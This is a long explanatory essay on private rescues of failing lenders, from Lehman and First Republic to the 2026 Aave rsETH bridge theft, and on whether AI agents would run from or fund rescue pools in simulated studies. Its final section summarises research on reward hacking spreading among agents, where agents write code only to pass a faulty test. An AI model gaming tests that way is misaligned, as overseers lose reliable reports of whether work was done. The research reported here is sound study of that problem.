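Lehman was an investment bank with about $640 billion of assets. It had invested heavily in property and relied on short-term loans. Bankers wondering whether the state would pay for a rescue had two recent examples. In March the New York Fed had lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, one of the two firms that had paid nothing toward the 1998 rescue. On September 7 the government had taken control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

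On the evening of Friday, September 12, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, called together the heads of the largest Wall Street firms, as McDonough had done ten years earlier. Paulson told them there would be no public money. On Saturday the firms divided the work. Some examined Lehman's worst assets, others considered a joint investment like the one in 1998, and others prepared for a bankruptcy.

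Lehman had two possible buyers, Bank of America and the British bank Barclays. Bank of America wanted the government to take on tens of billions of dollars of Lehman's assets. When the government refused, Bank of America turned to Merrill Lynch, and on Sunday it agreed to buy Merrill for about $50 billion. Barclays wanted Lehman without its worst property assets, and by Sunday morning the other firms had tentatively agreed to finance those assets.

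The Barclays deal then failed because no one guaranteed Lehman's trades until the sale was complete. Without that guarantee, Lehman's customers and lenders would leave on Monday. Under British rules, Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could give one. British regulators would not waive the vote, and the American authorities would not provide the guarantee themselves. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15.

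The bankers may have held back on Friday because they expected the state to pay, as it had for Bear Stearns. That explanation does not fit well with Sunday, when they tentatively agreed to finance the assets Barclays did not want. Nobody knows whether they would all have signed, but by then most of them seem to have taken Paulson's refusal seriously.

The missing guarantee explains more about why Lehman was not rescued. In 1998 the creditors could put a fixed sum into Long-Term Capital Management and give its trades time to recover. Lehman ran a large business with customers who could leave at any moment, so a rescuer had to promise to cover whatever came due. A creditor can compare a payment of $300 million with a loss of $400 million, but it can't easily compare a payment that has no upper limit.

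The other firms were also weak. Many owned property assets like Lehman's, and Merrill was looking for a buyer itself. On Sunday ten banks announced a $70 billion pool. Each would contribute $7 billion and could borrow up to a third of the total. Like the clearinghouses, they kept their joint resources for their own members. This probably explains why no group of firms bought Lehman after Barclays dropped out.

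People still dispute whether the state could have paid. Paulson and Bernanke, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later said the Fed could not legally lend because Lehman lacked enough good collateral. The economist Laurence Ball argued in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman did have enough, so the Fed could have lent, and that politics influenced the decision not to.

The government carried out its threat not to pay for a rescue of Lehman, but two days later it could not do the same with the insurer American International Group (AIG). On Monday the New York Fed asked JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to organize a private loan of about $75 billion for AIG. They could not find enough lenders, and on Tuesday the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion itself. Bernard and colleagues suggest that after Lehman's failure AIG's creditors could absorb much smaller losses, so its bankruptcy might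 have brought down many of them. In their model, a government cannot credibly refuse to pay under those conditions. Bank of America's private purchase of Merrill also later needed government support, after the bank tried to withdraw.

### First Republic, March to May 2023

First Republic was a San Francisco bank that made large mortgages to wealthy customers. It had about $176 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, roughly two-thirds of that above the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance. On March 10, 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, which also had many deposits above the limit, and First Republic's depositors began to withdraw their money. On March 12 the government promised to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed, but it made no such promise for First Republic.

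That week Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen discussed a private rescue with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan. On March 16, 11 banks announced that they would deposit $30 billion in First Republic:

| Banks | Deposit by each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| BNY Mellon, PNC, State Street, Truist, U.S. Bank | $1 billion | $5 billion |

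The deposits were uninsured, paid a market rate of interest, and had an initial term of 120 days. They were much safer than the shares that creditors bought in 1998, because depositors at a failed American bank are paid before its bondholders and shareholders.

The banks could also hope that the state would protect their deposits, as it had just done elsewhere. In the example of the ten creditors, a higher chance of public money makes refusing more attractive, but here it reduced the expected loss from joining. Suppose a bank deposits $5 billion, First Republic has an even chance of failing, and uninsured depositors would then lose 10 percent. The bank's expected loss is $250 million. If the state would cover that loss four times out of five, the expected loss falls to $50 million.

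The banks had other reasons to join. The largest ones had cash to spare because customers leaving smaller banks had been moving their deposits to them. Another failure might have spread the run, and the banks may also have found it hard to refuse the Treasury secretary. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

The deposits gave First Republic time, but its share price fell by about a third the next day. On April 24 it reported deposits of $104.5 billion at the end of March, including the $30 billion from the other banks. Its customers' deposits had fallen by about $102 billion in three months.

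Some people blamed the speed of the run, and a larger pool might have lasted longer. But the bank had also lost a great deal on its mortgages, most of which it had made when interest rates were low. At the end of 2022 they were worth about $19 billion less than borrowers owed on them, while the bank's equity was about $17 billion. The bank could have survived if its depositors had stayed and accepted low interest until the mortgages were repaid. Once the depositors left, it had to borrow at close to 5 percent to replace their money. If a bank earns 3.5 percent on $100 billion of mortgages and pays 5 percent to finance them, it loses $1.5 billion a year. The bank paid market rates on the $30 billion too, so that money helped with the shortage of cash but not with these losses.

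In late April, according to press reports, First Republic's advisers tried to persuade large banks to buy some of its assets above market value. This would have reduced First Republic's shortfall, but the buyers would have been sure to lose money on the purchase, and no deal followed. A bank that wanted First Republic's business could also expect better terms by waiting for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to take over.

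On May 1, less than seven weeks after the eleven banks made their deposits, regulators closed First Republic and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan. JPMorgan paid the FDIC $10.6 billion and took over all of First Republic's deposits. In return, the FDIC agreed to share losses on the loans and provided $50 billion of financing. JPMorgan repaid the other ten banks their $25 billion and canceled its own $5 billion deposit. The deposit insurance fund, which banks finance through premiums, lost an estimated $13 billion.

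## 2022 to 2026: rescues among lending systems run by software

Aave is a lending system in decentralized finance, or DeFi, where programs do the lending and trading. It runs on Ethereum and other blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers, and no agency like the FDIC backs it. In April 2026 a thief borrowed about $193 million from Aave against stolen tokens, and a run of about $10 billion followed. Aave, its founder and other crypto firms raised the rescue money without a public body to bring them together.

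### How the software lends

Aave's lenders put tokens into a shared pool and earn interest. A borrower must first pledge other tokens worth more than the loan. Nobody checks who the borrower is; the program only compares the debt with the value of the collateral, using prices from a feed called an oracle.

Aave lent up to $93 of ether (ETH), Ethereum's own currency, against every $100 of the tokens at the center of the April crisis. Suppose a borrower takes the full $93. If the debt rises above 95 percent of the collateral's value, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying it and taking collateral worth slightly more. If the collateral slips to $97, for example, a liquidator who earns a 1 percent bonus repays the $93 and takes tokens worth $93.93, and the lenders lose nothing. But if the collateral drops straight to $80, it covers only about $79 of the debt after the bonus. The other $14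 is bad debt, which the pool's lenders bear unless somebody else does.

The haircut here was only 7 percent, while the old clearinghouses deducted 25 percent or more. A small haircut makes some sense when the collateral's value follows the currency of the loan, but it gives almost no protection if the collateral loses its backing.

Lenders can withdraw at any time, but only what borrowers have not taken from the pool. Loans have no due date, so Aave cannot call them in. The program raises the interest rate steeply as the pool empties, to encourage borrowers to repay and new lenders to deposit. No lender of last resort can step in if that fails, because no institution can create ether at will.

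Aave has two reserves. One is a scheme called Umbrella, which pays some lenders extra for agreeing to take losses first. The other is the treasury of the Aave DAO, a "decentralized autonomous organization" in which holders of the AAVE token vote on spending and rules. Small groups of guardians and risk managers can freeze a market or change interest rates in an emergency, but larger decisions need a vote.

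### Wormhole and Bybit

Private firms had covered big crypto thefts before. In February 2022 a thief created 120,000 unbacked ether tokens through Wormhole, a system for moving tokens between blockchains. The trading firm Jump, which owned Wormhole's developer, replaced the ether, then worth about $320 million, within about a day. Jump could make the decision alone, and it had a large stake in the outcome.

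In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether from the exchange Bybit. Bybit said it could bear the loss, but it needed ether quickly to meet withdrawals, and rival exchanges lent to it. One, Bitget, lent 40,000 ETH without interest or collateral and got it back within days. Bitget itself lost $388 million in September 2026. Daodu (2026), in *Changpeng Zhao Offers Support to Bitget After $388 Million Hack*, reports that the founder of its rival Binance offered to help but named no amount, assets or deadline.

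Aave was in a harder position in April 2026 than Wormhole or Bybit had been. It had no rich owner, and much of the money was permanently lost, so short-term loans between rivals could not solve the problem.

### The theft and the run

The stolen token was rsETH, which an organization called Kelp DAO gives people as a receipt for ether they lock up to earn rewards. Each rsETH represented about 1.07 ether. Kelp locked rsETH on Ethereum and issued copies on other networks so people could use it there. This arrangement, called a bridge, is sound only while there are at least as many locked tokens as copies.

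Before releasing locked tokens, Kelp's bridge relied on a single verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, to confirm that somebody had given up copies. According to Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*, the attackers took over two computers that supplied the verifier with data and flooded the backups with traffic. At 17:35 UTC on April 18, the verifier approved a forged message, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, leaving only 223 rsETH to back the copies.

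The thief pledged 89,567 of the tokens on Aave, borrowed ether against them and had no reason to repay. Loans from two similar systems, Compound and Euler, brought the total to about $236 million. The thief did all this in 46 minutes, while the response took more than five weeks:

| Time since the theft | Event |
|---|---|
| 46 minutes | Kelp paused rsETH, which blocked further thefts |
| 77 minutes | Aave's guardians froze new deposits of rsETH and loans against it |
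| About 85 minutes | Aave's main pool of ether ran out |
| 2 days and 10 hours | A council on the Arbitrum network secured 30,766 ETH from the thief |
| 6 days | Aave's token holders received a request for 25,000 ETH |
| 10 to 13 days | They voted on it |
| 18 days | Aave liquidated the thief's loans |
| 25 to 38 days | The rescuers refilled the bridge |

Aave's program never began liquidating these loans itself because its oracle kept reporting the official rate at which Kelp exchanged rsETH for ether. At that rate, the loans looked sound.

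The ether that lenders could withdraw from the main pool fell from $689 million to $1.5 million in two hours. The thief had borrowed only about $122 million from that pool, and other people took the rest. Lenders who were too late to withdraw then borrowed about $300 million in stablecoins (tokens meant to stay worth a dollar) against their trapped deposits. Within 12 hours, this borrowing had drained the two main stablecoin pools, though neither was directly connected to Kelp.

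Other lending systems lost much less on the same day. Glassnode estimates that Morpho, which keeps its pools separate, lost about $1 million. SparkLend had stopped accepting rsETH in January and lost nothing.

Aave's guardians also froze the ether pools. Glassnode dates the freeze to 02:28 UTC on April 19, while Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* puts it at about 02:00 on April 20. By either time, the main pool had been empty for at least seven hours, and the freeze blocked new deposits that might have refilled it.

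Aave's risk managers then cut the interest rate on ether loans. On several smaller networks it fell from between 8.5 and 10.5 percent to 3 percent. This was the opposite of Bagehot's advice, and at least one forum user wanted Aave to raise rates. But many borrowers had pledged forms of ether to borrow more ether, with margins of around 3 percent, and a few weeks of high interest could have pushed them into liquidation. Liquidators normally receive a borrower's collateral as ether they can sell at once. With the pools empty, they could get only a claim on the pool, so many might have stayed away. The cut probably prevented some forced sales, but it also gave borrowers less reason to repay.

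### How big the loss was

Kelp had secured 40,373 rsETH, but people on other networks held 152,577 copies. Somebody had to bear the loss on the missing 112,204, and Kelp had not decided who. Aave's report therefore estimated its bad debt for two cases:

| Who bears the loss on rsETH | Loss per token | Aave's bad debt |
|---|---|---|
| All holders | 15.1% | $123.7 million |
| Only holders on other networks | 73.5% | $230.1 million |

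Aave would have lost less in the first case because spreading the loss over all rsETH holders would have used up the small margin on every loan, while concentrating it would have left the margins on Ethereum untouched. On a loan of $93 against $100 of rsETH, a 15.1 percent loss leaves a shortfall of about $8, and a 73.5 percent loss leaves about $66. In the second case, Aave's lenders on Mantle, a smaller network, would have lost 71 percent of their ether, and those on Arbitrum 27 percent.

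Aave's own reserves were not enough for that. Umbrella held about $54 million for the main ether pool and nothing for the other networks. By April 20, the depositors of 80 percent of this money had given notice to withdraw it, and Aave's report recommended a pause to keep them from leaving. The treasury held $181 million, but $54 million of that was in AAVE tokens, whose price had just fallen by about a fifth. Aave might have covered the smaller estimate without outside help by spending most of its treasury.

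The lenders had good reason to run. In the first case the loss was only about 1.5 percent of the main pool, but if four-fifths of the lenders had left before Aave divided the loss among them, the rest would have lost 7.7 percent. A user made this argument in a reply to the incident report, warning that if Aave unfroze the pool, people with automated trading programs would withdraw before ordinary lenders could.

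### DeFi United

Within 48 hours Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, and the firms that work for the Aave DAO were assembling a coalition, which they named DeFi United. It planned to refill Kelp's bridge rather than pay Aave's lenders directly. Once every rsETH was worth 1.07 ETH again, the thief's collateral would cover the thief's debts at Aave, with some ether left over.

Others had already recovered part of the money. The Arbitrum Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over that network, took 30,766 ETH (about $71 million) from one of the thief's addresses and put it in a wallet that only Arbitrum's token holders could unlock. That was more than any single contributor later offered as a gift. TokenLogic (2026), in *rsETH Incident Funding Update*, a proposal to Aave's token holders, set out what remained:

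| | ETH |
|---|---|
| Value of all copies on other networks | 163,183 |
| Secured by Kelp | −43,168 |
| Frozen on Arbitrum | −30,766 |
| Left over from the thief's collateral at Aave | −12,323 |
| Left over from the thief's collateral at Compound | −1,845 |
| Gap for the coalition to fill | 75,081 |

The incident report shows that the first figure was the total claim of everyone who held copies, although TokenLogic describes it as the amount the thief extracted.

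About 45,000 ETH of the recoveries would take weeks to arrive, so the coalition also needed short-term loans for that amount. The remaining 75,081 ETH was a loss that someone had to cover by donating or borrowing.

By late April the coalition had these main pledges, according to TokenLogic and Whale Alert's *Aave DAO asked to commit 25,000 ETH to coordinated rsETH recovery* (2026):

| Contributor | ETH | Form |
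|---|---|---|
| Mantle | Up to 30,000 | Loan |
| Aave DAO (subject to a vote) | 25,000 | Gift |
| Stani Kulechov | 5,000 | Gift |
| EtherFi | 5,000 | Gift |
| Lido | Up to 2,500 | Gift |
| Ethena, Ink, BGD Labs and two individuals | About 2,000 together | Gift |
| Golem | 1,000 | Gift |

Several of these contributors had a lot to lose. Lido issues a receipt token for ether, and Aave's main market held $3.1 billion of that token. Aave also ran a separate market for EtherFi. Mantle and Ink run networks where Aave's lenders faced heavy losses if Kelp protected only the holders on Ethereum.

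Mantle took the biggest risk of the outside contributors. It offered to lend for up to three years at Lido's reward rate plus 1 percentage point, secured by 5 percent of Aave's revenue and about $11 million of AAVE tokens. At $2,300 per ETH, a loan of 30,000 ETH was worth $69 million. If Aave's revenue stayed at the 2025 level of $145 million, Mantle's share over three years would be about $22 million, which together with the tokens would cover less than half of the loan. A clearinghouse committee would have refused such terms. Mantle must have trusted Aave to repay the rest from other funds or valued the rescue for its own sake.

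Aave promised that its 25,000 ETH would not shrink if more gifts came in, and that later gifts would go toward repaying Mantle. This dealt with free riding by leaving Aave to repay more itself if other firms held back. In the worst case, Aave would give 25,000 ETH and repay another 30,000, almost three-quarters of the gap.

By April 27 the group had committed about $240 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026). *How Aave Recovered From Its $293M Bridge Exploit in 40 Days* (2026) puts the final commitments at more than $300 million and adds Kelp, LayerZero, Compound and Consensys to the contributors. The gap was only about $173 million, so both totals must include loans and overstate what the contributors gave up. How much each contributor paid in the end is unclear.

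### The objections

Most commenters on the proposal wanted Aave's lenders to get their money back, but many disliked the terms. Some objected that AAVE holders would pay for a failure at Kelp and LayerZero, whose contributions several commenters thought too small. Others replied that AAVE holders were responsible because they had chosen to accept rsETH as collateral. That is a good argument for repaying the lenders, who had no say in the choice, but a weaker guide to how Aave, Kelp and LayerZero should have split the cost.

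Another commenter, Robby Greenfield, supported the payment but wanted Aave to adopt binding rules on collateral before releasing any money. He wrote that Aave had covered a $1.9 million loss in 2022 without much reform, and that doing so again would be "paying the bill and leaving the kitchen on fire." He thought a proper review would have capped loans against the copies of rsETH at 50 percent of their value, because a single verifier protected the bridge. Others agreed with him about the rules but said there was no time to settle them before paying.

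TokenLogic replied in the same forum thread that Aave's risk adviser, LlamaRisk, was already writing new rules, and that making the payment conditional on them would cause delay and uncertainty. TokenLogic then put the payment to a vote earlier than Aave's procedures normally allow. One critic called this tone-deaf, and another suspected that Aave Labs, the company that develops the software, had enough votes to decide the result anyway.

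People who thought the lenders should take the loss argued that a rescue would create moral hazard. One wrote that "Aave is not a bank" and that if lenders came to expect insurance, the next loss might be too large to cover. Another said that bailouts encourage "everyone in the market to lie about the risks users face." They wanted lenders to demand higher interest on loans backed by risky collateral.

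One argument for paying was commercial. A lender who had withdrawn in time wrote that they would return only if every other lender was repaid in full and Aave tightened its rules. If many lenders agreed, refusing to pay could have cost Aave more than 25,000 ETH.

The critics were right that Aave was creating an expectation of future rescues, since TokenLogic itself cited the 2022 payment as a precedent. But lenders in a shared pool cannot choose which collateral their money supports, so if they had lost money, they would mainly have learned to leave Aave. Separate pools, such as Morpho's, let lenders choose the collateral.

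The promise also had limits. Users who had lost money on Aave's Harmony market after an earlier bridge theft asked why nobody had rescued them, and one estimated the bad debt there at only about $1 million.

### Closing the loans and refilling the bridge

The thief's loans stayed open for 18 days. Because the oracle still showed a sound price, nobody could liquidate them until Aave's token holders voted to change it temporarily. The coalition submitted one proposal, canceled it and submitted another. During the wait, one user complained in the incident report's thread that the "DAO process is extremely slow," and another wrote that their own loans were becoming risky while their ether was stuck.

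Aave liquidated the loans on May 6 and sent the collateral to a wallet that DeFi United controlled, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). The people behind Umbrella lost nothing. The coalition refilled the bridge in five installments between May 13 and May 26. The last installment, 20,373.72 rsETH, brought the total above 116,000, according to Digital Money Box's *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* (2026).

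By May 26 the copies of rsETH were fully backed again. Aave had restored its normal limits on borrowing against ether about a week earlier, and Aave Labs' *AL Development Update* (2026) says that lenders could again withdraw ether on all the affected networks. The lenders recovered their deposits, but the plan paid no compensation for the interest or trades that people missed during the weeks their money was stuck.

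The ether frozen on Arbitrum caused a separate dispute. Many people attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. On May 1, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a notice that barred Arbitrum's token holders from moving the ether. The lawyers argued that it was now North Korean property, which their clients could claim. Aave's company asked a federal court in New York to lift the notice.

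The judge allowed Arbitrum's token holders to send the ether to Aave, and about 91 percent of the votes were in favor. But the creditors kept their claim to it, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. The court had not settled that claim by May 31. If the creditors won, the coalition would have to find another $71 million, because it had already counted the frozen ether toward the refill.

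### Faster defenses and stricter collateral

Within hours of the theft, users asked Aave to automate its defenses. One wrote under Aave's first notice of the incident that the guardians "operate on human timelines," while thieves act as fast as the network can process their orders. A common suggestion was to limit how much anyone could borrow in a given time. If Aave had capped new loans against rsETH at $20 million an hour, the thief could have borrowed only about $26 million before the guardians froze the market. The cap would also have delayed honest borrowers who wanted large sums.

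Some of the other ideas would not have worked. The lender who had withdrawn in time proposed that Aave automatically stop lending if a token's price fell 10 percent in half an hour, but the price Aave used never moved. An automatic check would have had to compare the tokens locked in the bridge with the copies on other networks, which would have exposed the theft at once. Automatic freezes are also risky, because a false alarm that blocked withdrawals could frighten lenders into a run.

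Stricter collateral rules took longer. On November 11, almost seven months after the theft, LlamaRisk proposed that Aave's main market stop accepting several riskier tokens, including rsETH, and that newer software handle them instead. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) reports that these tokens made up $1.33 billion of collateral and supported $1.03 billion of debt. Greenfield was right to worry that reform would lag behind the payment, but lenders could not have waited until November for their money.

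## Could private coordination contain failures among AI agents?

At Aave, software did the lending, but people organized the rescue. AI agents could take over both jobs, borrowing and paying on behalf of companies and deciding whether to help when another agent's owner cannot pay. Most evidence of how they would behave comes from simulations, and the case for rescue funds is largely inferred from the bank rescues.

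### What money can fix

Suppose 1,000 clinics use agents to order medicines. One agent orders $50,000 worth by mistake, so its clinic cannot pay the supplier, and the supplier cannot pay the manufacturer. A rescue fund could handle this debt much as a clearinghouse would have, by lending the clinic $50,000 against the fees its patients owe so that the payments go through. The fund gets its money back if the clinic is only short of cash, but the fund's members share the loss if the clinic is insolvent.

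Now suppose the developer of one model finds a dangerous flaw and withdraws it, so a quarter of the clinics' agents stop working. The fund can compensate these clinics, but it cannot order their medicines. For that they need another model, or staff who still know how to do the job. If four developers each serve 250 clinics and have enough computers for 300, the three that remain have room for only 150 of the 250 stranded clinics. In general, if n equal developers each use a share u of their capacity, the rest can take over from one of them only if

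(n − 1)(1 − u) ≥ u.

With four developers, each must keep at least a quarter of its capacity free. The clearinghouses faced a similar limit with cash. A fund would have to pay for spare capacity before the failure, because there might be none to buy afterward.

Other harm is permanent, although compensation helps the victims. An agent might send patients' records to strangers, or order the wrong drug for a patient who then takes it. A fund could do more good in these cases by paying to check agents in advance and refusing members whose agents fail the checks.

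### Who would pay

A clearinghouse loan certificate carried the name of the bank that owed the money. But when a clinic's AI agent makes a mistake, the clinic, the firm that sold the agent and the developer of the underlying model may all deny responsibility.

Suppose a mistake causes $90 million of losses, and each of three companies sees a 20 percent chance that a court will make it pay the whole amount. None has reason to offer more than $18 million to settle, so their offers total at most $54 million, $36 million short of the losses. If they had agreed on their shares beforehand, each would know what it owed. Aave, Kelp and LayerZero had no such agreement before the theft of April 2026, and Aave's token holders had to vote on a large gift while people were still arguing about who was to blame.

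Insurance also settles in advance who will pay for losses. If 1,000 clinics each have a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 in a year, an insurer can expect to pay about $500,000, so a premium somewhat above $500 per clinic covers it. This works when the mistakes that cause the losses are unrelated. Losses from a flaw in a model that many customers use are the most likely to require a rescue, but an insurer has good reason to exclude or cap them because those customers would all claim at once.

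Developers could also warn one another about flaws, as clearinghouse members examined one another's books. The banks did this partly because they were jointly liable for losses. A developer that doesn't share its rival's losses may prefer to see the rival's customers leave, as Stillman did in 1907 when he expected to gain from failing trust companies. A common fund would give developers a stake in one another's safety, although that too is an inference from the banks.

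*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes containing crises within the markets where AI agents trade. It calls a market permeable if a crisis there can spread to the human economy. Its suggestions include limits set in advance, credentials that show which agents can be trusted, and perhaps a separate currency for agents. For example, if agents could exchange no more than $1 million worth of that currency for dollars each day, a sudden $50 million loss among them could not drain $50 million from ordinary banks overnight.

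Tomašev and colleagues have not tested these ideas, and they point out that no single company controls how permeable the market is. Each company gains by connecting its own agents to ordinary customers and banks, while everybody shares the added risk. Building the barrier therefore raises the same free-rider problem as paying for a rescue.

### A pool that is too small

Many firms also depend on the same few suppliers. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) cites British figures showing that the three largest providers supplied 44 percent of the third-party AI models that financial firms used in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists four AI-related vulnerabilities, including markets that move together and dependence on outside providers. The danger for a rescue pool is correlated failure,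 in which many members fail at once for the same reason, leaving few to help.

Suppose 100 firms each run one agent, and each agent has a 2 percent chance in any year of a failure that costs $1 million. The firms pay $60,000 each into a pool of $6 million. On average, there will be two failures a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than six in a year is about 0.4 percent, so the pool should run out about once in 250 years.

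Now suppose 40 of the agents use the same model. Each has a 1 percent chance of failing on its own, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in the model makes all 40 fail together. Each of these agents still has about a 2 percent chance of failing overall.

| | Independent failures | 40 agents on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the pool runs out in a year | 0.4% | 1.1% |
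| Loss in a year when the shared model fails | Does not apply | At least $40 million |
| Most the pool could then pay per dollar lost | Does not apply | 15 cents |

To cover the missing $34 million, the other 60 firms would have to pay about $570,000 each, more than nine times their original contribution. They would get little warning, since the shared flaw has a 90 percent chance of not showing up in the pool's first ten years.

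The firms could raise the pool to $40 million, charge users of popular models more, or admit no more than six users of any one model. They could also limit how much each agent can spend. If an agent can lose at most $50,000 an hour and its owner needs two hours to stop it, the shared flaw costs no more than

40 × $50,000 × 2 = $4 million,

which the original pool can cover. If the owners need four hours, the loss could reach $8 million and exhaust it. Aave's users suggested a similar cap on borrowing after the April theft. Such a cap limits unpaid debts, but it does nothing for a clinic whose agent has stopped working.

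### Do agents run?

Agents with the same model do not always make the same choice. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated an investment fund whose investors could withdraw early. Some investors used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, and others used language models.

The Q-learning investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was strong enough to survive. Suppose staying pays $1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while leaving always pays $1. Staying is the better choice because it pays $1.08 on average. But an algorithm that gets the bad outcome early may estimate that staying is worth less than $1. It then stops choosing to stay, so it gets no new data to correct the estimate.

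The language models never took their money out of a strong fund. They were less predictable when the fund was of middling strength and its survival depended on how many investors stayed. There, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do. When each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, their choices became more alike. Copies of a model may therefore act differently when they must predict one another's choices, but fail together if the model has a flaw.

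In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) studied banks and borrowers whose survival depended on their lenders. In one game, 15 depositors, all copies of the same language model, decided over 12 rounds whether to keep their money in a bank that could repay them all if they stayed. In another, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower as the loans fell due. Seven models played each game five times.

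Fu and colleagues then let the agents promise to leave their money in. In one version, the bank or borrower offered to pay for these promises, and in another it asked for them without offering payment. In a third, the agents could form their own coalition, modeled partly on the clearinghouses.

| Arrangement | Games in which the bank survived | Games in which the borrower repaid everyone |
|---|---|---|
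| No agreement | 8 of 35 | 6 of 35 |
| Paid promises | 19 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Unpaid promises to the bank or borrower | 25 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Coalition | 26 of 35 | 20 of 35 |

Early promises seem to have mattered most. When agents committed more than 45 percent of the money in the first three rounds, 82 percent of the games succeeded, compared with 37 percent when they committed 10 percent or less. Some of that gap may come from models that would have stayed anyway. Paying for promises worked less well because the payments added to the bank's debts, so the bank bought few promises.

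The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. With a coalition, five of the seven models saved the bank every time, but the two GPT models saved it in only one game out of ten. DeepSeek's depositors never broke the bank, even without an agreement, but without one its lenders brought down the borrower in every game. A model's behavior in one kind of crisis therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

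The design probably exaggerates the runs. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software drew the decision at random. A depositor that reported 10 percent in every round would have had about a 72 percent chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds. The design may also make the agreements look more effective than they would otherwise be, because the software enforced every promise and allowed no false statements about them. Agents with different owners might break their promises or lie about them. Each game used copies of a single model, so the results do not show how a mixed group would behave.

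*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) used a language model to play human depositors in a simulation of the panic of March 2023. About 81 percent of the uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with about 35 percent of the insured. More connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster. Because the model played people and the researchers scripted part of the banks' distress, this is weaker evidence about agents acting for their owners. Still, it suggests that a promise of repayment can slow a run without stopping it.

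### Will agents pay into a pool?

A depositor who stays in a bank loses nothing if the bank survives, but paying into a rescue pool always costs an agent something, so it may prefer to let the others pay.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in games of this kind. In one of them, each of three players gets 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if none does. If two contribute and the third refuses, the third gets 2 points and the others get 1 each. A player scores more by refusing, whatever the others do. When the models played only once and had no way to bind one another, they consistently refused.

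Contracts and mediators encouraged cooperation most. If a contract makes anyone who refuses to contribute pay 0.6 points to the other two, a lone refuser ends up with 1.4 points, less than the 1.5 from contributing. A mediator could get the same result by offering to play for all three and contributing only if all three accept. Repeated play also encouraged cooperation, but much less when partners kept changing. An agent that meets a new partner at every trade lacks the years of dealings that Morgan could draw on with the people who asked him for help.

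Better reasoning did not necessarily make earlier models more generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played a contribution game for 15 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens per round. OpenAI's o1-mini, which worked through problems step by step before answering, contributed only 5.4, and 69 percent of the time it gave no more than a quarter of its tokens. Agents could also join a group whose members could punish or reward one another. The most cooperative models nearly always joined it and gave many more rewards than punishments.

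*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a rescue pool. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out all their savings with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The two outcomes are equal when p is one-half, and below that the group does better on average by contributing nothing.

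Five current models played 3,950 games in all. Four of them contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. These games differ from those of Tewolde and colleagues, which produced seemingly opposite results. Refusing always paid more in their games, while here a player who holds back may cause a disaster and lose everything.

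The models' contributions also depended on the instructions. The basic version said the group "must" reach the target and gave the player no goal of its own. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3, but it still contributed about 20 when the risk was only 10 percent. Under this instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that contributed little at low risk (7.7 units) and a full share at high risk (20.1). Most of the models seem to contribute a fair share out of habit, which helps a pool in danger but also puts money into pools that are not worth filling.

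Some pools failed because they were one contribution short. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so with five partners that always contributed 2, the pool stopped at 118. In another test, one copy of Qwen3-235B joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which always reached the target when it played only with copies of itself. Only 11 of these 30 mixed groups reached the target.

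In 1998 the creditors of Long-Term Capital Management could make another round of offers when their first ones fell short. A pool with a fixed deadline and no margin can't make up a shortfall afterward. Huynh and colleagues calculate that if Qwen3-235B had contributed 2 units whenever it skipped the last round, 92 percent of the 323 failed mixed groups that included it would have succeeded. Collecting every contribution at the start would have the same effect, though they did not test this.

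### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a common scheme may also read one another's work, and they can learn to cheat from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its answer was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. Cheating meant breaking the instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

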